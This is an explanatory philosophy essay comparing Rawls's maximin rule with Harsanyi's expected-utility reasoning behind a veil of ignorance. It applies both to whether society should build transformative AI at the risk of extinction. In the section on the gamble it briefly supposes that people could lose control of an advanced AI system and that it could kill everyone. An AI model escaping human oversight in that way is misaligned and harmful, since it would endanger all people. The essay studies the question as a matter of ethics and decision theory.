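# Maximin or Expected Utility Behind a Veil of Ignorance: Choosing Whether to Risk Extinction for the Benefits of Advanced AI

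## What is a choice behind a veil of ignorance, and how does it apply to a gamble with extinction?

A veil of ignorance is an imagined limit on what people know while they choose rules for their society. They know how societies work in general, but not which member of their own society they will be. The American philosopher John Rawls named the idea and made it famous, though the economist John Harsanyi had published a version of it in 1953, four years before Rawls first used it in print. Both men thought it a good way to think about fairness, but they disagreed about what people in that situation would choose. Rawls argued that they would make the worst position in society as good as possible, while Harsanyi argued that they would choose the highest average well-being.

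Most of the argument since then has been about income and liberties. But the veil of ignorance also applies to decisions that put every member of a society at risk at once, which may include the decision whether to build very advanced AI.

### The original position and the people in it

In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls (1971) imagined the members of a society agreeing, once and for all, on the principles that will govern their institutions. He called this situation the original position. Housemates are in a small version of it when they agree how to split the rent before drawing lots for the rooms.

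The veil of ignorance is the restriction that makes the agreement fair. A teacher who covers the names on exam scripts before marking them uses a thin veil. Rawls's veil is much thicker. It hides from the choosers their class, wealth, talents, values and generation, and even whether they are cautious or like to take risks. They keep their general knowledge, including their understanding of economics, politics and human psychology.

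Rawls called the choosers the parties. Each wants to do as well as possible and has no interest, kind or envious, in how the others do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* explains that in later work he preferred to picture them as trustees acting for someone else. A lawyer who manages an inheritance for a child she has never met is in roughly that position. She does not know what the child will want from life, but she can be fairly sure that more money and more freedom will help.

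### Two rules for choosing

The parties don't know how their choice will turn out for them, so they need a rule for choosing under uncertainty. Rawls and Harsanyi disagree about which rule that should be.

The maximin rule tells a person to choose the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad. Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, gave an example meant to make the rule look silly. Someone in New York has two job offers, a dull and badly paid one in the city and an excellent one in Chicago that they would have to fly to. Because the plane could crash and kill them, which is worse than having a poor job, maximin requires them to stay in New York, however safe the flight and however good the Chicago job.

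The rival to maximin is the rule of choosing the option with the highest expected utility. Utility is a number for how good an outcome is for a person, and an option's expected utility is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by the outcome's probability. Suppose the poor job in New York has a utility of 4, the excellent job in Chicago 10 and death 0, and that one such flight in a million crashes. The expected utility of Chicago is then 0.999999 × 10, or 9.99999, compared with 4 for New York, so by this rule the traveller should take the flight.

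Behind the veil, expected utility and maximin apply to positions in society. Arrow (1973), in *Some Ordinalist-Utilitarian Notes on Rawls's Theory of Justice*, compares the two rules for a society of *n* members in which the *i*th member has utility *u*ᵢ. Harsanyi, and before him the economist William Vickrey, gave each party a probability of 1/*n* of being each member, so a party values the society at the average utility, (*u*₁ + … + *u*ₙ)/*n*. Rawls's parties value it at the smallest of the *u*ᵢ. Rawls did not think people should use maximin in everyday life, but he argued that special features of the original position make it reasonable there.

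### The gamble

Transformative AI usually means AI powerful enough to change human life about as much as the industrial revolution did. The size of its possible benefits is hard to estimate. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) expects that AI well beyond human ability could speed up medicine enough to cure all diseases and reverse ageing, and could help to prevent wars and counter new bioweapons. The danger is that people could lose control of such a system and it could kill everyone. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, regard that as close to certain and want nations to enforce a global ban.

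*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) describes two serious mistakes that heads of government could make when considering a treaty to halt advanced AI development. If they wrongly continue, humanity goes extinct, and if they halt, their countries risk missing out on economic, scientific and medical benefits and falling behind any country that stays outside the treaty.

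Bostrom reduces the matter to a choice between launching now, with some chance that everyone dies immediately, and never launching. In the numerical case below, society likewise can either build transformative AI and accept a probability *p* that everyone dies, or forgo the technology.

| Group | Forgo | Build, and it succeeds (probability 1 − *p*) | Build, and it fails (probability *p*) |
|---|---|---|---|
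| Better-off 90% of living people | 10 | 20 | 0 |
| Worse-off 10% of living people | 2 | 10 | 0 |

The figures are fictional. Nobody has measured the utility of a world with transformative AI, and *p* has no value yet because people who study the question give wildly different estimates. Zero stands for immediate death, and the worse-off tenth have a utility of 2 because their lives are hard but still worth living to them. If the project succeeds, they reach the level that the better-off have without it. The better-off gain slightly more (10 points against 8), so the gap between the groups grows even as everyone's life improves.

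The table also measures outcomes in utilities, as Harsanyi did. Rawls's parties compare what he called primary goods, such as rights, opportunities and income, which are useful whatever one wants from life. Using a common scale lets us apply both rules to the same numbers, but choosing utilities as that scale concedes a point to Harsanyi.

The table simplifies the choice in three ways. First, it gives forgoing AI a single certain outcome, which makes forgoing look safe. Bostrom would object that about 170,000 people already die every day and that other technologies may also threaten humanity. He rejects the comparison of AI development with Russian roulette and prefers that of a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation. The operation might kill the patient today, but the disease will kill him before long. In the table, the 10 and the 2 have to account for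 ordinary ageing and death. Second, the table treats the choice as now or never, whereas Bostrom spends most of his paper on *when* to launch, since a delay might make the technology safer while people go on dying in the meantime. Third, the table leaves out rivalry, since only one society chooses and no competitor builds the AI anyway.

### Why consult imaginary people?

A surgeon can justify exposing a patient to a risk of death by getting the patient's consent, but nobody can get consent from all eight billion people who would face a risk of extinction. Many of them are small children, and some of the adults would certainly refuse. Giving everyone a veto would therefore stop the project, and going ahead despite the refusals would expose people to a risk they had turned down.

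Another problem with simply asking people is that their answers would depend on their circumstances. An eighty-year-old with a failing heart has much less to lose from a catastrophe than a healthy child, and more to gain from rapid medical progress. Answers would also depend on what people own. *Hedging the Singularity* (2026) models a household that can veto AI development at some cost to itself. If the household cannot buy the shares that matter, such as founders' stakes in AI companies, and is sufficiently risk-averse, it vetoes development even when the winners would gain enough to compensate the losers. With the same small cost of vetoing, a household that can buy those shares never vetoes such development.

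Rawls illustrated this sort of bias with taxation. A man who knows he is rich may rationally call welfare taxes unjust, and a man who knows he is poor may rationally call for them. Behind the veil, neither knows which he is. Nobody can hold out for better terms, because nobody can tell which terms would be better for him. Since all the parties have the same information and reason equally well, an argument that convinces one of them convinces the rest. Rawls concluded that one can treat the whole agreement as the choice of a single person picked at random. This makes the veil attractive for the AI gamble, because nobody can get the consent of eight billion people, and the veil offers instead a choice that everyone would make under fair conditions.

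Economists more often analyze such questions by imagining a planner who already cares about everybody. The planner in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) would give up a substantial share of consumption even where the long-run risk of extinction looks almost negligible, particularly if she is patient about the future and AI-driven growth is fast. This is informative, but whoever specifies the planner's objective has already decided how to weigh one person's gain against another's loss. The veil is meant to derive those weights from a choice made by self-interested people.

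Applying the veil to a single decision departs from Rawls's use of it. He meant his parties to choose principles for a society's basic institutions, and he warned against carrying over intuitions from decisions about who gets what. The departure is smaller if the parties choose a standing rule for when a society may expose all its members to a chance of death for the sake of better lives. The table then describes one case under that rule.

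### Does an imaginary agreement bind anyone?

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin made the best-known objection to this approach in his 1973 essay *The Original Position*. A real contract is a reason to hold people to its terms, even if they later regret signing, but Dworkin wrote that a hypothetical contract is "no contract at all", so it gives no such reason.

He asks the reader to imagine a poker game in which the players find, in the middle of a hand, that the deck is a card short. One player proposes to throw the hand in. Another, who is about to win, refuses. Telling him that he would have agreed to the proposal before the game is no use, because he never actually agreed. The argument for throwing in the hand is that it is fair and sensible, and his imaginary agreement adds nothing to that argument.

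Suppose a man does not know on Monday that his painting is valuable, and he would sell it for $100. On Tuesday he learns what it is worth. No court should force him to sell it for $100 on Wednesday because he would have accepted that price on Monday. Now suppose, for the sake of argument, that the parties behind the veil would accept some small risk of extinction. An AI executive tells a healthy thirty-year-old woman who opposes the gamble that she would have agreed to it had she not known who she was. She can reply that she never did agree, and that what she would have agreed to in ignorance does not bind her now. A dying man could give the same reply if a government banned the technology that might have saved him and cited a hypothetical agreement to forgo it.

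Dworkin does allow that hypothetical consent sometimes counts. A doctor who finds a man unconscious and bleeding may reasonably ask whether the man would agree to a transfusion. The doctor is asking what this patient, with his own beliefs, would want in his actual circumstances. The parties behind the veil do not know their own beliefs or circumstances, so their agreement is not evidence of what they would want given those beliefs and circumstances.

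Rawls anticipated this difficulty in *A Theory of Justice*. He asks why anyone should take an interest in an agreement that nobody ever made, and answers that the conditions built into the original position are "ones that we do in fact accept", or that reflection could persuade us to accept. For instance, most people already believe that being rich is no reason to favour a principle that suits the rich. The veil combines such beliefs into the conditions for a choice, and working out what someone would choose under those conditions shows what the beliefs jointly imply. A person who accepts the beliefs but rejects the result is being inconsistent, not breaking a promise. The *Original Position* entry likewise says that the exercise gives nobody a new duty.

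If the device works that way, Dworkin's examples do not apply to it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contemporary Approaches to the Social Contract* judges his objection decisive only against theories that rely on people's power to bind themselves by consent, and most modern contract theories, including Rawls's, do not rely on that power. Dworkin was closer to Rawls than his slogan suggests. He quotes Rawls's answer, calls the original position a "halfway point in a deeper theory", and says he is one of the readers who find it a natural way to think about justice.

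Part of Dworkin's criticism survives, however, and it matters more for a gamble with people's lives than for a tax schedule. He points out that ignorance changes what is in people's interest, as well as stopping them from proposing rules that favour themselves. Someone with a betting ticket on an outsider might do well to sell it before the race for twice what he paid, but it would still be unfair to take it from him at that price when the horse is about to win. Rawls's reply therefore works only for those who agree that each thing the veil hides is irrelevant. Most people will agree about wealth, but willingness to take risks is a harder case. Rawls hides that too, yet a person who hates to gamble with her life may well think that a decision about such a gamble ought to respect her attitude.

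So an argument from the veil cannot replace the consent of the people at risk, and its strength depends on how defensible its description of the choosers is. Two parts of that description are in dispute when the stake is human extinction. One is the rule the choosers should use, which could be maximin, expected utility or something between them. The other is who the choosers are. Rawls said that the original position is not a gathering of everyone who could ever live, but extinction would determine whether billions of possible people live at all.

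## Why did Rawls think the parties would guard against the worst outcome?

In section 26 of *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls has the parties compare two ways of organising a society. One is the principle of average utility, which requires institutions to make average well-being as high as possible. The other is Rawls's own proposal, the two principles of justice. The first gives everyone the same basic liberties, such as freedom of conscience. The second allows social and economic inequalities only where everyone has a fair chance at the better positions and the inequalities work to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged. This last requirement is the difference principle. The liberties take priority, so a society that can secure them may not trade away anyone's freedom of religion for faster growth.

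Rawls first gives an argument that doesn't involve risk. Behind the veil, nobody can bargain for more than an equal share or has a reason to accept less, so the parties begin with equal shares of everything. But some inequalities would leave everyone better off. Higher pay for surgeons, for example, could persuade more people to go through the training. The parties don't envy one another, so they don't object to such inequalities. However, whoever would gain least can insist on comparing any proposal with equal shares, and so has what Rawls calls "a veto". Rawls thought this argument made his principles plausible, but he wanted a more systematic one, so he turned to the maximin rule.

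### Choosing as if an enemy will assign your place

Rawls observes that his principles are the ones a person would choose for a society in which his enemy will assign him his place. Peres (2021), in *The Harsanyi-Rawls Debate*, traces the maximin rule back to the statistician Abraham Wald and explains that someone who follows it acts as if nature were an opponent trying to do him as much harm as possible. Rawls's parties don't believe in such an opponent, and he says they should not reason from false premises. But he claims that their situation makes it sensible to be as cautious as if they believed in one.

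Rawls illustrates the maximin rule with a table of gains and losses, in hundreds of dollars. A person chooses a row, and circumstances outside their control determine the column.

| Decision | Circumstance 1 | Circumstance 2 | Circumstance 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −7 | 8 | 12 |
| B | −8 | 7 | 14 |
| C | 5 | 6 | 8 |

A person who follows maximin chooses decision C, because its worst result is a gain of $500, while A could lose $700 and B could lose $800. If the three circumstances are equally likely, C also has the highest expected gain, about $633 against $433 for each of the others. But if circumstance 1 has only a 10% chance and the others have 45% each, the expected gain is $865 from B and only $680 from C. A person who follows maximin would still choose C, because the rule doesn't use probabilities.

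Rawls calls maximin an "unusual rule" and says the natural thing is to work out the expected gain from each decision. So he has to explain why the parties should use maximin instead.

### The three conditions

Rawls, borrowing from the economist William Fellner, lists three features of a situation that make maximin reasonable. The person choosing has no reliable basis for estimating probabilities. He cares very little about gaining more than the minimum that maximin guarantees him. And the other options could have outcomes that he could hardly accept.

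A diabetic who is sailing alone, with enough insulin to get home, might be in such a situation. The crew of a passing ship offers to swap her supply for a sealed crate, which could contain a slightly more convenient kind of insulin or nothing useful. She has no idea which is more likely, she has little to gain, and without insulin she will die. Refusing the swap seems sensible, not timid.

The veil of ignorance leaves the parties in the original position with no basis for estimating probabilities. They don't know what kind of society they live in or what place they have in it, and Rawls adds that they can't even list the possibilities. They could still treat every possibility as equally likely, following the principle of insufficient reason. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace applied this principle to two urns with different mixtures of black and red balls, arguing that if we don't know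 which urn is in front of us, we should assign the same probability to each. Rawls has his parties discount probabilities based only on this principle, because the decision is too important and they must be able to justify it to their descendants, for whom they are less willing to take risks than for themselves.

Rawls also considers whether facts about society could justify assuming equal chances. Francis Edgeworth, a nineteenth-century economist, had argued that self-interested people could accept a policy of maximising utility because their gains and losses would even out over many decisions. Rawls answers that this works only if each decision has small and temporary effects and some mechanism spreads the benefits. Abolishing tariffs on imported food, for example, may permanently alter the relative positions of landowners and industrial workers, and nobody can count on a later decision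 to reverse it.

Even a modest version of the equal-chances assumption requires a lot of information. In *Avoiding risks behind the veil of ignorance*, Weithman (2025) considers what the parties would need to know to work out their chances of belonging to each social class. They would need to know how many people each class would contain under every principle on offer, and Weithman thinks it implausible that anyone could know this for some of the principles. A critic can reply that this ignorance is partly due to how Rawls set up the veil, since under a thinner veil the parties could know how many of them are poor without knowing who they are.

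Rawls's case for the satisfactory minimum depends on whether his principles would produce a workable and reasonably efficient society. If they would, even its least advantaged members would have secure liberties and a decent standard of living, and the parties may see little reason to try for more. Rawls calls this argument "practically decisive" if liberty has priority, because the parties then have no wish to risk their liberties for extra income. He spends much of the rest of the book trying to show that life under his principles would be satisfactory.

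Rawls thinks the principle of average utility might permit outcomes the parties could hardly accept. Under some conditions, it might justify "if not slavery or serfdom, at any rate serious infractions of liberty", provided that others gained enough. He leaves open whether this would ever happen, but he thinks the parties would be unwise to take the chance when they have an alternative that rules it out.

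That argument assumes that the worst-off would do worse under utilitarianism, which depends on how the economy works. Chung (2022), in *When utilitarianism dominates justice as fairness*, models the choices of people with different productive abilities and finds that utilitarian institutions leave everyone better off than Rawls's would when those differences are large enough. In that case the parties don't need a theory of risk to prefer utilitarianism. But Chung compares overall well-being, and Rawls would not let higher well-being make up for a loss of basic liberty.

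### A millionth or nothing

Rawls himself gives an example in which maximin looks absurd. One option yields either 0 or *n*, and the other yields either 1/*n* or 1. Maximin favours the second option because its worst outcome, 1/*n*, is better than 0. When *n* is a million, following the rule means giving up the chance of a million to guarantee at least a millionth. Rawls agrees that following maximin is irrational once *n* is large enough.

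Rawls raises the example because people make a similar complaint about the difference principle. They find it extraordinary that the justice of giving the rich another billion dollars should depend on whether the poorest gain or lose a penny. He replies that such choices don't come up. A society can't move wealth between people however it likes, and under his principles the better-off earn more only in ways that help the worst-off, for example because higher pay covers the cost of training. He also expects wider education and open competition to reduce large inequalities over time.

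Arrow finds this unconvincing. A government can cut both welfare payments and taxes on high incomes, which helps the rich and hurts the poor, so the interests of the two groups don't always move together. He also imagines medical procedures that keep some people barely alive, with little satisfaction, but cost so much that everyone else is reduced to poverty. Maximin would apparently require society to provide them. Arrow adds that if everyone's interests did rise and fall together, Rawls's dispute with utilitarianism would be pointless, because maximin and utilitarianism would recommend the same policies.

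Arrow's objection weakens the difference principle more than it weakens Rawls's case for using maximin in special circumstances. A guaranteed millionth is not a satisfactory minimum, and getting nothing is hardly worse than getting a millionth, so the example fails two of Rawls's three conditions for using maximin. But the difference principle is supposed to apply to a society's institutions whether or not the poorest have much to lose, so the conditions don't protect it in the same way.

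### Promises that people could not keep

Rawls also argues for caution on the ground that the parties are making an agreement. He imagines a slaveholder who tells his slaves that slavery produces the highest average happiness in their society, and that behind the veil he would have chosen the principle of average utility even at the risk of being a slave. Rawls thinks the slaves can't object that nobody ever made such a choice, since his own theory relies on a hypothetical agreement too. They have to show that the parties would have rejected the slaveholder's principle.

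They can do so by asking whether anyone could honestly have agreed to it. A woman who borrows money to open a restaurant can sincerely take that gamble while planning to declare bankruptcy if the business fails. But if she promises her sister to repay a loan whatever happens, she should have good reason to believe she could keep paying even if the restaurant closed. Rawls concludes that people can agree to fewer things than they can rationally choose. His parties must be able to keep their agreement even if the worst happens, and he calls the difficulty of keeping it the strains of commitment.

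The strains are severe because the parties settle the terms of their whole lives and can't renegotiate when they find out who they are. Someone who agreed to average utility and turned out to belong to a persecuted minority would have to accept the persecution, and uphold the principle that allowed it, for the sake of other people's gains. Rawls doubts that human beings could do this, so he thinks nobody could promise it in good faith. *The Strains of Commitment* points out that this argument is independent of the case for maximin as a rule of rational choice. Even a party who thought the gamble was a good bet might have to admit that she couldn't promise to accept the result.

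Rawls's principles are demanding too, because people who benefit from unjust institutions may find it very hard to give up their privileges. Rawls answers that they could not have kept their position in any case, and that his principles never require anyone to accept a lifelong loss of freedom so that others can have more. He also concedes that if every available option carried similar risks, the parties would have to set the strains of commitment aside. This concession matters whenever the cautious option would also harm people, as forgoing a medical technology might.

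### Separating the rule from the principle

Many readers thought Rawls had derived the difference principle from an extreme fear of risk. Arrow took the argument to rest on a high degree of risk aversion and on the claim that the probabilities are ill defined. Rawls had tried to prevent this reading by refusing to call the difference principle "the maximin criterion", but economists used the name anyway. Rawls (1974) adopted it too, in *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*, but insisted that the criterion for distributing goods and the rule for choosing under uncertainty were "two very different things". He said he would give reasons for the criterion that did not depend on the rule.

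The difference principle and the maximin rule are easiest to tell apart when nothing is uncertain. Suppose a country can choose between two tax systems. Under the first, unskilled workers earn $30,000 and entrepreneurs earn $90,000. Under the second, workers earn $28,000 and entrepreneurs earn $200,000. Everyone knows these figures and which group they belong to. The difference principle favours the first system because workers do better under it. The maximin rule doesn't apply, because nobody faces any uncertainty. It applies only if a person must choose a tax system without knowing whether she is a worker or an entrepreneur, and it then also favours the first system.

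Other arguments lead to the same answer. Chung points to Rawls's argument from reciprocity, which holds that the better-off can't complain about terms that favour the people with least, because they need everyone's cooperation and already enjoy advantages to which nobody had a prior claim. This argument would work equally well for people who liked taking risks.

Maximin and the difference principle also differ in the AI case. Someone who applies maximin to the whole table of outcomes must forgo the technology however small the risk, because immediate death, with a utility of 0, is worse than the hard life, with a utility of 2. The difference principle ranks institutions by how their least advantaged members fare, and it does not imply that conclusion without a further view about how to treat uncertain outcomes.

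Rawls also described a version of the principle for cases where a change makes no difference to the worst-off. Society should then do the best it can for the second-worst-off, then the third, and so on. Rawls called this the lexical difference principle, and economists call the general idea leximin. He thought real societies would rarely need it.

In his 2001 restatement of the theory, Rawls reorganised the argument around two comparisons. He first compared his two principles with average utility as a society's only principle, and here he still used maximin as a guide. In this comparison the parties are protecting their basic liberties. A utilitarian government might restrict the worship of a small religious minority because the majority would benefit, and a party who accepted that risk would show that she did not understand what religious conviction means to people. Rawls then compared his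 principles with a mixed view that keeps the equal liberties and fair opportunities, guarantees a minimum income, and otherwise maximises average utility. Here he argued for the difference principle from reciprocity, without using maximin, and admitted that this argument was less conclusive. He also said it was a serious fault of his earlier book not to have made clear how little the difference principle depends on maximin.

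Rawls also no longer wanted to rely heavily on the absence of probabilities, because it raised difficult questions about what probability is. He said this condition has to hold only to a significant degree, as long as the guaranteed minimum is good and the alternatives could be intolerable.

But Rawls's argument still depends partly on the parties not knowing the probabilities. Suppose that life under his principles is worth 90 to a party, life in the majority of a utilitarian society is worth 100, and life in its persecuted minority is worth 0. If *q* is the chance of being in the minority, the expected utility of the utilitarian society is 100 × (1 − *q*), which is less than 90 whenever *q* is above 10%. If a party knew that *q* was 1%, the expected utility would be 99, and the party should take the gamble. A good minimum and a terrible alternative are reasons for caution, but they don't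 justify ignoring a probability that the parties know to be small.

Rawls would object to putting liberty of conscience on the same scale as income. He thought some interests were not negotiable, so no amount of extra income could justify risking them when a satisfactory alternative was available. He accepted that the argument reaches an impasse with someone who denies this.

### What Rawls did not claim

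Rawls's principles apply to a society's main institutions taken together, which he called its basic structure. He thought it was a mistake to judge the justice of each change in people's positions in isolation. He also did not intend the principles for dividing a fixed stock of goods among people whose needs and wishes are already known.

The primary goods that these institutions distribute include rights, opportunities, income and the social conditions for a sense of one's own worth. Parties who don't know whether they want to be monks or racing drivers can still compare societies by these goods. Rawls doubted that they could also value each possible life by the standards of the person living it. A party who did so would have to reason as though she had no aims of her own and were equally ready to become a monk or a racing driver.

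Primary goods also make comparisons simpler. One can apply the difference principle by identifying the least advantaged group and deciding what would improve its position, without having to measure how much worse off it is than everyone else, as maximising average utility would require. Rawls does not list survival as a separate primary good, although a person must be alive to use any of the goods he does list.

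Rawls says that his principles must be rational for anyone whose aversion to uncertainty about their fundamental interests is "within the normal range", so he doesn't assume that the parties are unusually timid. As Chung notes, rationality alone doesn't require the parties to use maximin or to maximise expected utility. Each rule needs further assumptions about what they know and how they should regard risk. By 2001 Rawls was describing maximin as a rule of thumb that helps the parties identify their fundamental interests, and he agreed with Harsanyi that using it for every decision under risk would be irrational.

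## Why did Harsanyi think the parties would maximise expected utility?

Harsanyi began by asking what distinguishes a moral judgement from a selfish one. A wealthy capitalist who prefers capitalism because socialism would make him a minor government official is only expressing his own interests. According to Harsanyi, he would be making a moral judgement if he chose between the two systems as though he were equally likely to take anyone's place in either. He may know that he is rich, but he has to make a serious effort to disregard it.

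*Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty* (Mongin and Pivato, 2018) describes Harsanyi's 1953 version of this argument as a sketch of a few lines. Harsanyi gave a fuller version in his 1977 essay *Morality and the theory of rational behaviour*, reprinted in *Utilitarianism and beyond* (Sen and Williams, 1982). There he says each person has two sets of preferences. Personal preferences guide most of daily life and favour oneself, one's family and one's friends. Moral preferences give everyone's interests equal weight and apply only in the "possibly very rare" moments when people force themselves to be impartial.

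### From equal chances to average utility

Take a society of *n* members with utilities *u*₁ to *u*ₙ. Under the equiprobability assumption, a party has a chance of 1/*n* of being each of them, so:

Expected utility = (1/*n*)*u*₁ + (1/*n*)*u*₂ + … + (1/*n*)*u*ₙ

= (*u*₁ + *u*₂ + … + *u*ₙ)/*n*, which is the average utility.

A party who maximises expected utility will therefore choose the society with the highest average utility. If the three members of one society have utilities of 9, 6 and 3, and those of another have 12, 8 and 1, the averages are 6 and 7. Harsanyi's party chooses the second society, while a party who follows maximin chooses the first, because 3 is more than 1. Harsanyi preferred the average to the sum that many earlier utilitarians used, but the two can rank societies differently only when the number of people varies.

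Nobody disputes the algebra, so a critic has to deny that the parties would maximise expected utility, that they have an equal chance of being each person, or that we can put different people's utilities on a single scale and add them up.

### What the utilities measure

Harsanyi took his utilities from the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who had shown in the 1940s how to derive them from choices between gambles. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, explain the method with fruit. Someone prefers bananas to strawberries and strawberries to coconuts. We can give a banana a utility of 1 and a coconut a utility of 0. If she is indifferent between a strawberry and a gamble with a 50% chance of a banana and a 50% chance of a coconut, the strawberry has a utility of 0.5. If she is indifferent when the chance of a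 banana is only 10%, the strawberry has a utility of 0.1. The choice of 0 and 1 is arbitrary, like the choice of endpoints on a thermometer, but the relative sizes of the gaps between outcomes are not.

Rawls objected that numbers obtained in this way reflect people's attitudes to gambling, which have no moral significance. Harsanyi thought this was a misunderstanding. He imagines a man who pays $5 for a lottery ticket with one chance in 1,000 of winning $1,000. The prize is only 200 times the price, but his choice implies that winning matters to him at least 1,000 times as much as losing $5. Harsanyi explains this by the man's circumstances. He may badly need the money for a deposit on a car, while losing $5 won't stop him paying for food and rent. Similarly, if someone risks his life to escape a government that has shut him out of university, we learn how much he wants an education, and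 Harsanyi sees nothing wrong with giving him priority for that reason.

This is more convincing for the student than for a man who buys lottery tickets because he enjoys the suspense. Two women might want a car equally badly and differ only in how much they hate losing money. They would choose different gambles and so have different utilities, but their choices alone wouldn't show whether the difference came from their desire for the car or their dislike of losing money.

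In the AI case, the table gives the better-off a utility of 10 without transformative AI, 20 if it succeeds and 0 if they die. If these are von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, a better-off person is indifferent between her present life and a coin toss between the life she would have if AI succeeds and immediate death, so the numbers are wrong for anyone who would refuse that coin toss.

Expected utility is therefore compatible with a good deal of caution. Rawls acknowledged that if average utility were defined with these numbers, it would reflect the strong aversion to risk that any normal person would feel in the original position. The stronger the aversion, the closer the principle of average utility would come to the difference principle, at least for economic benefits. He thought the two might be so close in practice that the difference principle should be preferred because it is simpler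 to apply.

### The case against maximin

A person who maximises expected utility will accept some risk of a terrible outcome for the sake of a better one, however cautious she is. The assumption behind this is called continuity. If she prefers the job in Chicago to the job in New York, and the job in New York to death, then some chance of a fatal crash, greater than zero, is small enough for her to take the flight to Chicago.

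How small the risk must be depends on her utilities. With the earlier figures of 10 for Chicago, 4 for New York and 0 for death, she would accept any risk of a crash below 60%. Most people value staying alive more than these figures imply. If the New York job had a utility of 9.999, she would fly only if the risk was below one in 10,000. Harsanyi called it "extremely irrational" to let a possible disaster settle a decision however improbable it is, and said that a person who followed maximin could never cross a street, drive over a bridge or get married.

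Rawls agreed that people shouldn't live like this, so the disagreement is about whether the original position is different. *Original Position Models, Trade-offs and Continuity* (Daskal, 2015) argues that the most natural reply for a follower of Rawls is to reject continuity. On this view, some things, such as basic liberties, are so important that no gain in income could justify even the slightest risk of losing them. Daskal doubts that many things are like that. People take a painkiller for a mild headache even if there is a tiny risk that it will interfere with the projects they care about most. He concludes that rejecting continuity might help to defend part of Rawls's principle of equal liberties, but not the difference principle.

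Harsanyi also argued that nobody can avoid using probabilities, whether or not they admit it. Suppose he offers you either $100 if a certain candidate wins an election or $100 if she loses. If you choose the first, you are treating her chance of winning as at least one half, and if you choose the second, as at most one half. Similarly, he says, someone who follows maximin acts as if the worst outcome had a probability of one, or nearly one. In the original position, they judge every society as though they were sure to be its worst-off member, and Harsanyi could find no justification for such a belief.

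A maximin chooser would take a certain $1 over a bet that pays $100 if the candidate wins, and also over one that pays $100 if the candidate loses, because each bet might pay nothing. If $100 is worth a hundred times as much to her as $1, the first choice makes sense only if the candidate has at most a 1% chance of winning, and the second only if that chance is at least 99%. No single estimate explains both choices, so the comparison with someone who has gloomy beliefs about the election isn't quite exact. Harsanyi would call this a further reason to think her irrational, while Rawls could reply that she never meant to make an estimate, because she had no evidence to base one on.

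Harsanyi also used Rawls's argument about descendants against him. He thought that a man who can't get a life-saving drug because his ancestor agreed to give the worst-off absolute priority would have a legitimate complaint against that ancestor.

### One dose for two patients

Harsanyi applied the same criticism to the difference principle. In his example, a doctor has two patients with pneumonia and enough antibiotic for only one. One is otherwise healthy and would recover fully with the drug. The other is dying of cancer, and the drug would give him a few more months. Harsanyi says the difference principle implies that the doctor should treat the cancer patient because he is worse off, whereas according to utilitarians and common sense the doctor should treat the patient who would benefit more.

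Rawls answered in 1974 that his criterion was not meant for small-scale decisions such as how a doctor should treat patients. Harsanyi called this defence "singularly inept". He pointed out that a country also has to decide whether its medical resources should go first to the patients who would benefit most or to the most hopelessly ill, and that this decision may affect hundreds of thousands of people. He asked whether Rawls believed that morality changed once a situation involved more than a certain number of people.

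Rawls has a better answer than the one about scale. He identifies the least advantaged by their share of primary goods, so a man dying of cancer may not be among them, because he may be rich. This answers the doctor example, but it leaves Rawls with little to say about how a health service should treat the dying, which a theory of justice should surely cover.

Harsanyi conceded that in most situations the two theories would have similar practical implications. He also accepted Rawls's claim that maximin sometimes leads to reasonable decisions, but only where it does about as well as expected utility would. For example, maximising expected utility would also lead the diabetic sailor to keep her insulin unless the chance of a useless crate was minute. Harsanyi even recommended maximin as an approximation in the study of taxation, where it spares economists from comparing people's utilities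 in detail.

Harsanyi insisted, though, that expected utility gives the better answer whenever the two rules differ substantially. His examples don't establish this, since he chose cases with tiny risks or tiny benefits to the worst-off. Rawls's persecuted minority is a harder test. Harsanyi had a partial answer, because he excluded sadism, envy, resentment and malice from the utilities that count, so a majority's pleasure in persecuting people would carry no weight. But a majority can also gain from oppression without malice, for example by buying cheap goods made by forced labour, and average utility counts those gains.

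### An argument without a veil

In 1955 Harsanyi also reached a utilitarian formula without asking anyone to imagine being somebody else. His aggregation theorem assumes that each individual's preferences between risky prospects obey expected utility theory, and that society's preferences do too. It also assumes that if everyone finds one prospect at least as good as another, society ranks it at least as high, and higher if somebody strictly prefers it. Harsanyi proved that society must then rank prospects by a weighted sum of individual utilities, *a*₁*u*₁ + *a*₂*u*₂ + … + *a*ₙ*u*ₙ, with positive weights.

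A simplified version of Gustafsson and Kowalczyk's explanation shows where the addition comes from. Ann likes apples, Bob likes strawberries, and both like coconuts least. In one coin toss, heads gives Ann an apple and Bob a strawberry, and tails gives each a coconut. In another, heads gives Ann an apple and Bob a coconut, and tails gives Ann a coconut and Bob a strawberry. In either toss, each has a 50% chance of getting the fruit they like, so neither minds which toss is used, and society must be indifferent too.

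Now let society's utility be zero when both get coconuts. Since society follows expected utility, half the value of pleasing both people must equal half the value of pleasing only Ann plus half the value of pleasing only Bob. So the value of pleasing both is the value of pleasing only Ann plus the value of pleasing only Bob.

The step from Ann's and Bob's indifference to society's is open to question. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, notes that people who value equality for its own sake have a reason to reject the unanimity premise for risky prospects. In the first toss, Ann and Bob always do equally well, while in the second, exactly one of them is always disappointed.

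The economist Amartya Sen accepted the mathematics of Harsanyi's theorem but denied that it led to utilitarianism. *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem* (Fleurbaey and Mongin, 2015) quotes his complaint that the theorem yields "only linearity". Utilitarians want to add up well-being, but Harsanyi had added up numbers that represent choices between gambles, and Sen saw no reason to assume that those numbers measured well-being.

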